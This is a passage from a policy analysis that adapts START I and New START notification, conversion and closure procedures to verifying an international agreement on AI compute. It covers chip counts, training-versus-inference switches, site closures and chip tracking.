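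Automated reports would be the best way to reduce the backlog of unreported chips in a hall that is filling quickly. Data center operators already use software to track which machines are installed and whether they work. If that software had sent a count every day, the number of unreported chips at Colossus 1 would have fallen from 22,000 to about 3,400. Inspectors would still have to compare the reports with serial numbers and electricity use. Daily reports would also reveal more about a company's operations than weekly ones, which might be enough once a hall is full.

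### Keeping the chips off until the notice has run

An agreement could also forbid owners to switch on new chips until 30 days after they sent the notice. This would delay only owners who sent it late. At Colossus 1, the first rack arrived on day 103, so a notice sent on day 73 would have caused no delay. If xAI had sent it on day 90, it would have had to leave its racks off until day 120, losing 17 days.

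The cost of a full month's delay can be measured by financing or by lost income. Epoch AI estimates that one Abilene building has a capital cost of about $3.9 billion, which would take $26 million a month to finance at an assumed interest rate of 8 percent. Lost income could be much higher. SpaceX says Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 of SpaceX's chips, or roughly $3,850 per chip. At that price, a building with 50,000 chips would lose about $190 million in a month, less whatever it saved on electricity.

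The equipment would also lose value while it stood idle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. That hardware loses value as newer chips come out, even if nobody has used it. The building and land will probably outlast several generations of chips, but an owner can't recover the hardware's lost month later.

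These figures are large enough to make owners careful about deadlines, but the rule would also affect some owners who had done nothing wrong. Suppose a storm damages a hall shortly before 50,000 chips arrive, and the owner wants to send them to another site with spare power. A strict 30-day rule would leave the chips sitting in boxes. Five days' notice, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would be enough for a move between two declared sites that inspectors had already seen, provided the owner reported the first planned delivery on time.

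Inspectors could check the rule with electricity meters. The first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 needed about 139 MW. Engineers have to turn chips on to test them, so the rule would have to allow some load. A limit of 10 percent of that load would have let xAI test about 10,000 chips at once. Running continuously, these chips could reach MIRI's training limit in just over a day, so to enforce a strict ban on training, inspectors would also need a way to check what the chips were doing during tests.

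The 30-day wait would have to end automatically, because a wait that the other side could extend would amount to a licensing requirement. A late start to the inspection should therefore not keep the chips switched off beyond the 30 days, unless the owner caused the delay.

### What builders would have to reveal

Most owners would probably worry more about disclosure than about a delay they could avoid by filing on time. A competitor that knew about a site early might bid for the same electricity or workers, and local opponents might organize sooner. Epoch AI mentions a ban on future data centers in Lordstown and opposition to another Stargate site in Michigan. These risks are a reason to keep notices between governments confidential, at least until the owner announces the project.

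But much is already public, especially in the United States. Epoch AI worked out Abilene's schedule from an air permit application with blueprints, a state filing with a completion date for four data halls, and company statements. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW between them. SpaceX's filing gives the number and model of chips in each cluster at Colossus 2. A rival government would have learned little from a construction notice for either site that it could not find out for itself, though it would have learned it sooner.

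Less information is available about Horinger, but it is still useful. A local government announced that Huawei had completed an acceptance filing for one of its buildings in September 2026, and Epoch AI used this to estimate when the building would open. To estimate the number of chips in another building, Epoch AI had to combine a reported capacity of 100,000 with a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the area. A notice giving the exact number of chips would reveal much more about Horinger than about Colossus 2, so China might reasonably see the exchange as unequal.

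Forecasts are the most sensitive part for companies in both countries. Permits may show how much power a building will have, but they rarely show which chips will arrive or when. Someone who knew the chip models and delivery dates could guess when a developer planned to start training its next model. To protect these plans, owners could forecast only the total H100-equivalents at each site by quarter. They would then name the chip models in the notice 30 days before delivery, when competitors would have little time to respond.

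## Giving notice when a site changes use

A listed site can change use without opening or closing. Under START I and New START, a facility could change category, for example from a storage depot to a repair shop, or a crew could alter a launcher or bomber so that it no longer counted, which the treaties called conversion. Each kind of change had its own notice rules. AI sites would need both kinds of rule, but their most important change of use happens in software, where notices are of little help.

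### A new category for an old site

START I treated a change of category much like a new site. Under the rules published by the US State Department, a party had to give at least 30 days' notice of the facility's new function, then send updated figures within five days after the change. If a depot was to become a repair shop on October 1, the first notice was due by September 1 and the second by October 6. New START dropped the advance notice and kept only the update after the change.

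Losing the first notice probably did little harm, because New START's other notices still tracked the missiles themselves. The loss could matter more for data centers. If an agreement closed some categories of site to inspection, such as those for classified work, an owner could reclassify a site just before inspectors were due. The agreement could prevent this by requiring 30 days' notice of the change and keeping the site open to inspectors until the 30 days ended.

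### Three notices for each conversion

Under New START, a party could convert a launcher or bomber so that it could no longer use the weapons the treaty limited. The item then stopped counting toward the treaty's limits, and the party could use it for other purposes. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes three notices for each conversion. The party sent the first at least 30 days before work began, the second within five days after it began, and the third within five days after it ended. For work from June 1 to June 20, the deadlines would have been May 2, June 6 and June 25. One message could cover several items. Early each year, the parties also told each other how many weapons they planned to convert or eliminate that year.

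The owner had a lot of choice in how to do the work. For submarine launch tubes and bombers, it could follow one of two listed procedures or develop its own. If the other side questioned a new procedure, the owner had to explain it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body, using drawings and photographs or, if both sides agreed, an on-site demonstration. The owner could keep using the procedure in the meantime.

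The first time a party converted an item of a given type, it exhibited the item and showed inspectors how to tell it from an unconverted one, so that they could look for the same features on every later item. After the third notice, a converted submarine had to be available for inspection at its base for 30 days. A converted bomber had to stay on the ground at a viewing site for the same period. On later visits, inspectors could check that nobody had reversed the conversion.

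### The dispute over Trident tubes and B-52H bombers

Inspectors could use these checks to see what a crew had changed, but the two sides disagreed about whether the changes were enough. The United States disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, or 56 in all. It apparently removed the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolted the covers shut. It also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. By September 2017 it had 800 launchers and bombers, the New START limit.

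Russia objected publicly on February 5, 2018, the day the limits took effect. Later that month, its Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "unilaterally excluding" the 56 tubes and 41 bombers from the count, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. In October the ministry said it still could not verify the American total, TASS (2018) reported. It also objected that the United States had stopped counting four silos, which Washington described as training silos that could not launch a missile. The ministry was still making both complaints in May 2021, according to The New Daily (2021). If Russia was right about all the tubes, bombers and silos, the United States had 901 launchers and bombers, 101 over the limit.

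Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the United States could put up to 2,000 warheads back on its converted weapons, according to Interfax. That looks too high for these tubes and bombers, though he may have been including other weapons. START I counted eight warheads on each Trident II missile, and a B-52H can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, which gives 448 for the tubes and 820 for the bombers, or 1,268 in total. That is still more than four-fifths of the 1,550 warheads New START allowed.

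The United States replied that its procedures were sufficient. The treaty did not require a conversion to be irreversible, and Russian inspectors could return to check that the tubes and bombers were still disabled. The Congressional Research Service notes that Russia could ask for a demonstration but had no right to demand a different procedure. But the treaty also required that the other side be able to confirm the result, and did not define what would count as confirmation. Acton and Vaddi, in a study for the Carnegie Endowment, seem right to judge that the United States chose its method for the submarines in good faith but would probably have complained itself if the roles had been reversed.

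The United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021 without settling the conversion issue. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission signed eight agreements between 2012 and 2017, starting with *Agreement Number 1* (2012). These agreements cover missile flight data, inspection equipment and reporting dates, but not conversion.

US plans later supported Russia's technical point about the bombers. A US law of December 2024 authorized the Air Force to make them nuclear-capable again once New START had lapsed. The law leaves the decision to the administration and sets a deadline of the end of 2029. The Air Force put the cost at $4.5 million (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*), or roughly $150,000 for each of about 30 aircraft. Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, quote an official in the B-52 program who called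 the work "relatively easy." They count 30 of the 41 converted bombers in the active fleet and ten in storage, with one lost in an accident. Restoring the 30 would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52s from 46 to 76.

The conversions were useful even though they were easy to reverse, because inspectors who kept visiting had a fair chance of noticing a tube or bomber that a crew had changed back. But inspections stopped in March 2020, and after that Russia had to rely on American notices and its own satellites. Inspectors need to check a reversible conversion repeatedly, and more often if the owner can reverse it quickly.

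### Three kinds of conversion at a compute site

An AI agreement could define conversion as any of the three changes in the table. The first two involve physical work and take long enough for a notice to be useful.

| Change | Usual time | What outsiders can see | Useful notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner refits a cryptocurrency mine or ordinary data center for AI | Many months | New cooling and power equipment | When work starts, 30 days before the first AI chips, and on completion |
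| An owner replaces old AI chips with new ones | Weeks to months | Sales and registry records, but little from above | 30 days before the first new rack, and on completion |
| A developer switches chips between inference and training | Minutes to hours | Nothing reliable | None |

### Refitting a cryptocurrency mine

Bitcoin mines attract AI developers because the mines already have large grid connections. Galaxy Digital, a cryptocurrency and investment company, bought the Helios mine in West Texas in December 2022. On March 28, 2025, it announced that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had committed to lease 133 MW of IT power there for 15 years. Galaxy planned to deliver the first capacity in the first half of 2026, nine to 15 months after the announcement.

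Converting a cryptocurrency mine for AI takes months because mining machines work independently and need little more than electricity and moving air, while racks of AI chips usually need liquid cooling, backup power and a fast network. Requiring notice thirty days before the first AI chips arrive would therefore not delay an operator who planned ahead. Requiring it earlier, when work on the cooling starts, would give the other side several months to ask questions.

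Converted cryptocurrency mines could add a lot of AI capacity. The 137 American mining sites that Koopmanschap and Barten cite have enough power, after cooling and other overhead, to run 7.5 to 9.4 million H100-equivalents, or around a quarter of the world's current stock. Owners won't convert all of them, and would have to find the chips first. But it would be worth giving every mine above 10 MW a short entry on the list, with its location, power and present use. A refit would then appear as a change to an existing entry, and an owner could not pass off a new AI site as an unlisted mine.

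Ordinary data centers are harder to cover this way because there are so many of them. An owner who refits only one hall may not need any new equipment outside. For these buildings, the delivery of AI chips would have to be the main trigger for notice.

### Replacing the chips

Replacing a site's chips can greatly increase its computing power without changing its category, power use or appearance from above. If a 100 MW site went from the lowest to the highest computing power per megawatt among the large sites in Epoch AI's data, it would gain 45,000 H100-equivalents, four times what a 10 MW site holds.

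The running count of arrivals and departures would show this, but the owner would send about 40 separate notices, one for every 5,000 H100-equivalents in each direction, and none would describe the whole project. A conversion notice could replace them. Thirty days before the first new rack arrived, the owner would report how many chips of each model it planned to remove and install, and where the old ones would go. It would confirm the final numbers within five days of finishing.

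New START's exhibitions would work well for AI compute sites. An owner installing a new model of server for the first time would open one and show inspectors how many chips it held and how to identify them. Inspectors could use what they learned at every other site with the same model. Negotiators would have no reason to copy the rule that kept converted bombers on the ground, because idle chips are expensive and inspectors can check most servers while they are running.

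### Switching between inference and training

Switching a site between inference and training takes only a change of software, so a developer might do it every night. Even one switch a week would require 156 notices a year per site under New START's three-notice rule. A hundred such sites would require 15,600, more than six times as many as the United States and Russia exchanged in their busiest recent year.

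Owners could put several switches in one message, but the timing would still not work because the first notice would be due 30 days ahead. A site that switched weekly would have to announce each change about four switches in advance, before it knew how busy its customers would be. The other side also could not check the notice, and an exhibition would be pointless.

Reinforcement learning makes it hard to define a switch between inference and training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with computers in many places. Some of them ran the model to generate attempts at problems, and others used the scored attempts to update its weights. A site that only generated attempts would be doing inference by any technical definition, yet its work would be part of a training run. An agreement that capped training would have to count that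 work toward the cap. Otherwise, a developer could do much of a large run at sites that it truthfully described as serving a model.

### What power use and network traffic reveal

Training and inference often look different on a power meter if nobody is trying to hide which one is running. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power use can rise and fall every few seconds. In inference, customers' requests arrive at different times, which smooths out the load. Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, found larger and more abrupt power swings in training clusters than in inference clusters.

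That difference may not last, because the swings can damage equipment and strain the grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes how to smooth them with filler calculations, on-chip controls and batteries. An honest company might therefore remove the evidence just to protect its equipment and the grid, and a cheater could use the same methods to hide it. Reinforcement learning would make the difference even harder to see, because it involves generating attempts at tasks, which draws power much as serving customers does.

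Network traffic is harder to disguise. Suppose groups of chips train a model with a trillion parameters by exchanging a two-byte correction for each parameter. Each exchange involves at least 2 terabytes per group, and in ordinary training there is an exchange at every step. A group that serves customers mostly sends text, which amounts to less than a megabyte a second even at 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second.

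Sites that generate attempts for reinforcement learning also send mostly text, but they have to keep receiving new weights as the model improves. A model that serves customers may keep the same weights for weeks. Frequent weight updates would therefore be a better warning sign than power use, although a developer could shrink the updates by sending only the weights that had changed or by compressing them.

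### Declaring permitted uses

The simplest alternative to reporting each switch is for owners to declare in advance what each site may do. Most would truthfully declare both training and inference, so the other side would learn almost nothing. A declaration would be more informative if the owner had to give something up to make it. Just as START I counted every deployed silo as full, an AI agreement could count every listed site as able to train unless its owner accepted restrictions that made training difficult.

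Converting a site to inference only would then require physical changes, with notices before and after the work and an inspection at the end. In return, the site might receive fewer visits or not count toward a cap on training capacity. Owners who wanted to keep the option of training could leave their sites in the training category.

START I also had a rule for partial changes. A party could lower the number of warheads counted for a type of missile at a base after giving 30 days' notice. But according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, it could not count different loads for missiles of the same type at one base. The lower number applied only when no missile of that type deployed there still had the higher load. The same principle could apply to a data hall, which would keep its training status until the owner had restricted the last rack.

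### Limiting the network

The most obvious restriction is to divide the chips into small groups and allow only slow links between them. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must also hold the corrections and other running totals. By the usual method, the same chips could train a model of only about 80 billion parameters. If the links between groups carried one gigabit per second, sending 2 terabytes would take almost four and a half hours.

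Developers have ways around such a limit. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023) reports training small language models with 500 times less communication than usual and little or no loss of quality. A developer could also keep some of the training data structures in ordinary memory outside the AI chips, though this would slow training. The limit would constrain reinforcement learning even less. A terabyte of new weights would take a little over two hours to arrive, but the chips could keep generating attempts with the old weights while the new ones transferred.

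Limiting groups to 16 chips would also hurt some honest owners. Companies often serve their largest models on much larger groups because it is faster and cheaper. An agreement could allow larger groups, but each increase would make training easier too.

The conversion would be about as reversible as the one on the Trident submarines. A crew could put the fast cables back in days, perhaps less for a single hall. Inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on the empty network ports and check them without warning, but a government that expected the other side to cheat would still make the same complaint that Russia made. To avoid this, the agreement should specify a minimum time for reconnection and who would test it, instead of only requiring that the other side be able to "confirm" the result.

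### Checking records of the work

A different approach lets owners change a site's use at any time but requires them to keep records that inspectors can check afterward. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes that AI chips occasionally save evidence of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would rerun selected parts of the training to see whether the records matched what the chips had saved. The check would be simpler at an inference-only site, because the weights should match a model the owner had declared.

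The method depends on chips that owners can't tamper with, which is hard to ensure for hardware already in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers adding separate monitoring devices to the chips and their network connections, so that inspectors would not have to rely on the chips alone. Engineers would still have to build these devices and persuade both governments that they contained no back door. The records could also reveal customers' requests and a developer's methods, so inspectors would need to check them in a place that neither side controlled alone.

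Once a site's records were complete and trustworthy, inspectors would need to check only a sample of them. Suppose a whole site secretly trained a model for one week in a six-month period, and that checking any hour of that week would expose it. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding the run if they checked about 75 randomly chosen hours. If the run lasted only a day, they would need to check about 510 hours. A 10 MW site could pass MIRI's proposed training limit in a day, so enforcing such a strict limit would probably require software to check every hour automatically.

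An agreement that only required governments to disclose their computing capacity would not need to track daily changes in use. It could count every site above the threshold as able to train, and require notice only of refits and chip replacements. A cap on training would need records as well as notices, because a notice of a switch is only the owner's claim about which program is running.

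## Closing a site and confirming that it is closed

Unlike most changes of use, closing a site means removing its chips, most of which still work. An AI agreement could copy much of START I's closure procedure, but it would also have to track the chips after their removal.

### START I's closure procedure

Section IX of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* sets out when a facility counted as eliminated. The owner had to remove all treaty-limited arms listed for the facility and all support equipment. It also had to destroy any silos and any fixed shelters for mobile launchers, but it could leave ordinary buildings in place.

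The owner did not have to announce the closure in advance. The State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* required 30 days' notice before weapons and launchers were destroyed or converted, but a closed facility fell under the general rule that a party report any change within five days. The other side would seldom have been surprised, though, because it received a notice each time missiles moved from the depot to another facility. A silo base also could not close until its owner had destroyed the silos, which required 30 days' notice.

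After the closure notice, the other side had 60 days to carry out a close-out inspection, in which it could search the whole site. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* explains that escorts had 48 hours to get inspectors there, instead of the usual nine, because surprise mattered less at a site the owner had already reported empty. After that inspection, or once the 60 days had passed, the site became open to formerly declared facility inspections. Each side could make up to three of these short-notice inspections a year, with no more than two at any one site.

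Close-out inspections covered bases, test ranges, and sites for loading, storage, repair, training and elimination, according to *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis (part 2)*. For other closed facilities, such as missile factories, the other side relied on satellites.

During the baseline round, START I also let inspectors make close-out visits to sites that had closed between the treaty's signature in 1991 and its entry into force in 1994. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, because an owner could otherwise empty a data center before the first count and never have to say where the chips went.

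### Why New START dropped close-out inspections

New START required more notice of a closure than START I did, although it required less notice of an opening. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, closing a facility required the same three notices as converting one, the first at least 30 days before the work began. The facility counted as eliminated once the listed items were gone and the owner had sent the last notice.

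New START had no close-out inspection. A closed site moved to the list of formerly declared facilities. If it had been open to inspection before, inspectors could still search it during one of their eight Type Two visits a year, but they could make no more than two of these visits to the same site.

The Union of Concerned Scientists explained that the parties dropped close-out inspections because fewer facilities were closing. The Congressional Research Service adds that the two governments were by then much more concerned with maintaining cooperation than with blocking every possible way to cheat. The Heritage Foundation's working group complained that only two of START I's verification provisions had survived "relatively intact."

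The small number of closures is a weak reason to drop the inspection, because rare inspections take little effort. Under START I, visits to closed sites had their own quota, and close-out inspections did not count against any quota. Under New START, each visit to an empty depot left one fewer for working depots and test ranges. That was probably tolerable for missiles, which the two sides also tracked by serial number. Most of the largest AI sites are only a few years old, so closures would be rare at first, and governments could inspect every one.

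### Destroying a silo

A silo was the easiest thing to close convincingly. Under START I, the owner first moved all missiles and support equipment at least 1,000 meters away, so that satellite analysts would not misread the work. Once the owner opened or removed the silo door, it had 180 days to get rid of the door and destroy the silo, either by digging it out to a depth of at least eight meters or by blowing it up to at least six. Until this was done, the silo still counted as holding a missile. The hole then had to stay visible to satellites for another 90 days. The treaty gave inspectors no right to visit because satellites could see all these steps.

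New START kept both methods and also let the owner fill the silo with debris and earth or gravel, or develop a new procedure. The site had to stay visible for 60 days after the work instead of 90, but the treaty added a right to inspect it within 30 days after the completion notice. If a crew finished on June 30 and the owner sent the notice on July 5, inspectors could come until August 4, and the site had to stay visible until they inspected it or until August 29, whichever came first.

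Mobile launchers were harder to deal with because an owner could repair them. Under the INF Treaty, a 1987 agreement that banned ground-launched missiles of shorter range, Soviet crews had cut up SS-23 launchers and then welded sections back onto some of the vehicles. START I therefore required crews to cut at least 0.78 meters off a road-mobile launcher's chassis and banned them from lengthening it again. The owner could still use the vehicle for other work.

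An owner that destroyed a silo could put its missile in storage, and START I did not limit the number of stored missiles of the kinds used in silos. This was a reasonable compromise because a missile is of little use without a launcher. An AI chip, however, needs only a server, electricity, cooling and a network, which its owner can find in thousands of buildings.

### What an empty hall proves

START I's test for closure would be too lenient about a data center's chips, and stricter about the building than it should be. The equivalent of "support equipment" would be the substation, cooling plant and network, which few owners would tear out because they make the building valuable to the next tenant. An AI agreement would have to let a site close with its power and cooling in place, and accept that someone could fill it with chips again. At the pace xAI managed at Colossus 1, 75,000 chips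 could return in about three weeks.

Occasional visits would not be enough to rule this out. Suppose an owner secretly refilled a closed hall for 60 days of the year, and inspectors made the two visits START I allowed, on random days. The chance that at least one visit fell within those 60 days would be:

1 − (1 − 60/365)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.30

An electricity meter would work much better. An empty hall draws little power, while 11,000 H100s would draw roughly 15 MW at Colossus 1's rate, and that is about the number of chips at which a 10 MW site would have to be declared. The meter would help less if the owner had moved ordinary servers into the building. Inspectors would then need to visit, and the site should have an entry for its new use.

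The threshold for removing a site from the list also needs to be lower than the threshold for declaring it. Under START I, a depot stayed on the list until its last missile had gone. If a compute site could leave the list by dropping just below the declaration threshold of 11,000 H100-equivalents, its owner could keep 10,900 and still be able to reach the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement in a little over a day. Requiring the site to fall below 1,000 first would prevent this and stop sites near the declaration threshold from repeatedly joining and leaving the list.

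### How long chips last and where they go

Companies expect AI servers to be useful for about five or six years. According to their annual reports for 2024, Meta decided to spread the cost of its servers over 5.5 years, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development. These are accounting estimates, and a chip can keep running after its owner has written it off. A chip may also change users long before it is written off, as the chips at Colossus 1 did when Anthropic replaced xAI as the site's user.

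Some chips do fail early. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, in which faulty chips caused 148 interruptions and faults in the chips' memory caused 72. That works out to roughly 9 percent of the chips a year. The share that failed permanently was probably lower, because technicians can often return a chip to service by restarting or repairing it.

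Resold chips are harder to track. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or around 5,000 chips at that year's prices. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called SANDKYAN. A seller emptying a data center could relabel chips the same way, and used chips would attract less attention than new ones. The chips in this case did not come from a closing data center.

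Little public evidence shows how many AI chips owners destroy. Microsoft says it reused or recycled 90.9 percent of its servers and components in 2024, but that figure combines working parts with scrap. Companies often shred disk drives to protect the data on them, but an AI chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so owners have less reason to shred a chip they could sell.

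### Counting the chips before they leave

START I's close-out inspection came after the arms had left the site, which would be too late for chips. Removing 100,000 chips at the pace xAI installed them would take about 29 days. With five more days for the notice and 60 for the inspection window, inspectors could arrive as late as 94 days after the first truck left.

New START's 30-day notice of intent is a better model. During those 30 days, inspectors could check a random sample of serial numbers while the servers were still in their racks. The owner would also file a plan showing where each group of chips was going. Inspectors could return after the last truck had left to confirm that the hall was empty.

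The table follows an invented site that closes with 100,000 H100s on its books.

| Where the chips go | Chips | Notices | Main check |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Another declared site | 60,000 | 30 days before the first arrival, then on departure and arrival | Sample of serial numbers at the new site |
| 250 buyers, in lots of 80 | 20,000 | Buyer, address and serial numbers for every lot | Buyers' registry entries and visits to some of them |
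| A warehouse | 10,000 | On arrival, then every three months | Seals and a sample count |
| A shredder | 8,000 | 30 days before, and within five days after | Inspectors read the serial numbers and watch |
| Unexplained | 2,000 | A report of the loss | Search of repair and shipping records |

**Transfer to a declared site.** The 60,000 transferred chips are the easiest to check, because every departure should match an arrival. They fill 7,500 servers, and inspectors could check a random sample of 299, as in the first count. The agreement should set a maximum travel time, perhaps two weeks, after which any chips that had not arrived would count as missing. Otherwise, an owner could claim for months that chips were still in transit.

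**Resale in small lots.** Each lot of 80 chips is below the 100-chip trigger suggested earlier for shipments to undeclared places, so a seller could ship all 20,000 without giving notice unless the trigger applied to a running total. During a closure, it would be simpler to require an entry for every lot. No buyer would have enough chips to need a declaration under a 10 MW threshold, but a company that secretly controlled 140 of the buyers would have 11,200.

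Visiting every buyer would be expensive, especially if some were abroad. If 25 of the 250 lots had gone somewhere other than the stated address, inspectors would need to visit 27 randomly chosen buyers for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such case. The registry could reduce the work by flagging buyers that shared an address, an owner or a bank account.

**Storage.** The 10,000 stored chips would also fall just below the threshold if the warehouse counted as a new site. They should stay on the list anyway, because the owner could put them back into use in weeks. START I required a party that had retired a type of mobile missile but not yet destroyed the missiles to report their number and location every three months, twice as often as the regular update. A similar rule would suit stored chips. Inspectors could also seal the crates, which is much easier than sealing servers in use.

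Storing working chips for a long time would be odd, because the owner would lose rent. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, 10,000 chips would rent for $38.5 million a month. Older chips would earn less, but an owner who kept thousands of working chips in boxes for a year should be able to explain why.

If chips are to be shredded, inspectors have to read the serial numbers first, because they can't read them afterward. Under START I, inspectors likewise confirmed a mobile missile's type and read its unique identifier before watching its destruction. At ten seconds per chip, one pair of inspectors could scan all 8,000 chips in about 22 hours. An owner might still put copied labels on broken chips and keep the good ones. To make this harder, inspectors could power on a random sample of the chips reported as working and check their keys against the registry.

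Verifying the destruction of missiles took less effort under New START. Inspectors could examine the remains afterward instead of watching the work, and the owner gathered the remains into batches so that two visits a year would cover at least half of them. Batching would also help with chips, but inspectors would have to see the chips before they were shredded.

### The missing 2 percent

The 2,000 unexplained chips are only 18 percent of the roughly 11,000 that would require a declaration under a 10 MW threshold. Together they would draw about 2.8 MW, so a satellite analyst would probably not notice the building that held them. Under an agreement meant only to show where each country's largest sites are, losing track of this many chips would make little difference.

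This loss would matter far more under MIRI's draft agreement, because 2,000 missing chips is 125 times its limit of 16 H100s. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, they could reach the draft's training limit in about six days. If an owner closed six sites of this size and lost 2 percent of the chips at each, 12,000 chips would be missing, enough to exceed the 10 MW threshold as well.

The count before departure would help inspectors work out when the chips disappeared. If 250 whole servers were already missing, a sample of 299 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If inspectors found nothing wrong in the sample, the loss probably happened during the move, and they could focus on the trucks and the buyers.

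START I's rule on accidental losses would be a poor model for AI chips. It let the owner decide whether an item had been lost, and the item stopped counting from the date in the owner's notice. Missiles are rarely lost, so a party that reported several losses in a year would have raised suspicion. With chips, the same rule would let an owner reduce its declared total by reporting a theft. START I was stricter about items damaged beyond repair, which the owner still had to destroy under the treaty's procedures, including any inspection they required. Failed chips should be treated the same way, so that a chip stops counting only after inspectors have seen it or its remains.

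Missing chips could stay on the owner's record and count toward any cap on computing power, just as a silo counted as holding a missile until its owner destroyed it. The building could still close, and a new tenant would not be responsible for the missing chips. An owner who later found the chips could clear the record by showing them to inspectors.

Some allowance for honest mistakes would be sensible, but like the trigger for notices, it should be a fixed number of chips, not a percentage.

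## Who files the notices and who may read them

Under START I, each side reported almost entirely on weapons that its own armed forces kept. According to the State Department's *START Treaty*, neither side could base its missiles and bombers outside its own territory, so it was clear which government had to report each one. AI chips mostly belong to companies, which often install them in other countries. Those companies would have to report to a government, which would then report to other governments.

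### The chain from the building to a foreign government

A single site can involve several companies. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so none of the three could complete a notice alone. The table assigns each fact to the party best placed to know it.

| Party | Facts it should answer for | What others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the land and buildings | Location, boundary, power supply and start of construction | Satellite images and permits |
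| Chip operator, which owns or runs the servers | Number, models and serial numbers of the chips, and when they arrived or left | The chip registry and sales records |
| Tenant, which rents the computing | What it uses the chips for | The operator's records |
| National authority | Whether the country's list is complete and went abroad on time | The other side's satellites and inspections |
| Foreign counterpart or international body | When each notice arrived and who has read it | Message receipts and access logs |

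If each company files only its own part, each may assume that another has reported the site. One company should therefore be responsible for the whole notice, probably the building's owner until the first chips arrive and the chip operator after that. In a shared building, the owner should remain responsible, because no single tenant can tell whether the building's total passes the threshold.

The national authority is the government office that collects the notices and sends them on. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to have one. In a compute agreement, each government should be responsible to the others for everything its companies report, because a foreign government can't fine or question a company like Oracle. Otherwise, a government could blame every gap in its notices on a careless company.

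The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had to acknowledge a START I message within an hour, so almost all of a five-day notice period was available for collecting the facts. If companies had three days of that period and the authority had one, one day would be left to deal with problems. The authority could not check much in a day, so it should forward the notice unchecked and correct it later if necessary.

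When a company's site is abroad, the host government should send the notice, since only it can let inspectors in. The company's home government could also report the site, giving the other side two entries to compare. This would work only if home-country law applied to the company's foreign subsidiaries.

Two governments can exchange notices directly, but a wider agreement would probably need an international body. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time. The paper recommends a new AI body modeled on the OPCW, which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because the OPCW has experience with industry.

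### What the law requires in late 2026

The United States came close to having the domestic half of this chain. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large AI computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. In January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most capable models.

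In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register 2024). It would have covered clusters that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second. The proposal did not specify the precision of those operations, so the threshold is about 50,000 H100s if they are 8-bit and about 101,000 if they are 16-bit. At the average power per unit of compute for today's largest sites, that is between 46 and 92 MW. Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

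Companies would have reported every quarter on anything they planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. It would have had another 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

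A six-month forecast gives more warning than START I's 30 days, but a project that starts just after a deadline can go unreported for almost three months. Work at Colossus 1 began on April 24, 2024, nine days after the April 15 filing date that would have applied. If xAI had settled its plans only that week, its first notice would have been due on July 15, seven weeks before it announced that 100,000 chips were running. Its answers to Commerce's questions could have come on August 14 or later, and Epoch AI thinks 25,000 chips were in operation by then.

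The proposal also left a cluster's location off the list of topics that Commerce's questions had to cover, although the executive order required companies to report the location. The listed topics concerned AI models and national security risks. Commerce could have added a question about location, but a compute agreement should require the location in the first notice.

The proposal also did not clearly cover every company involved in a site. At Abilene, Oracle clearly possesses a cluster, but OpenAI could say that it only rents one, and Crusoe could say that it only developed the buildings. The rule covered American companies' foreign branches but apparently not subsidiaries incorporated abroad. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked Commerce to let company staff and outsiders report voluntarily, which would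 have given the government a second source when a company left something out.

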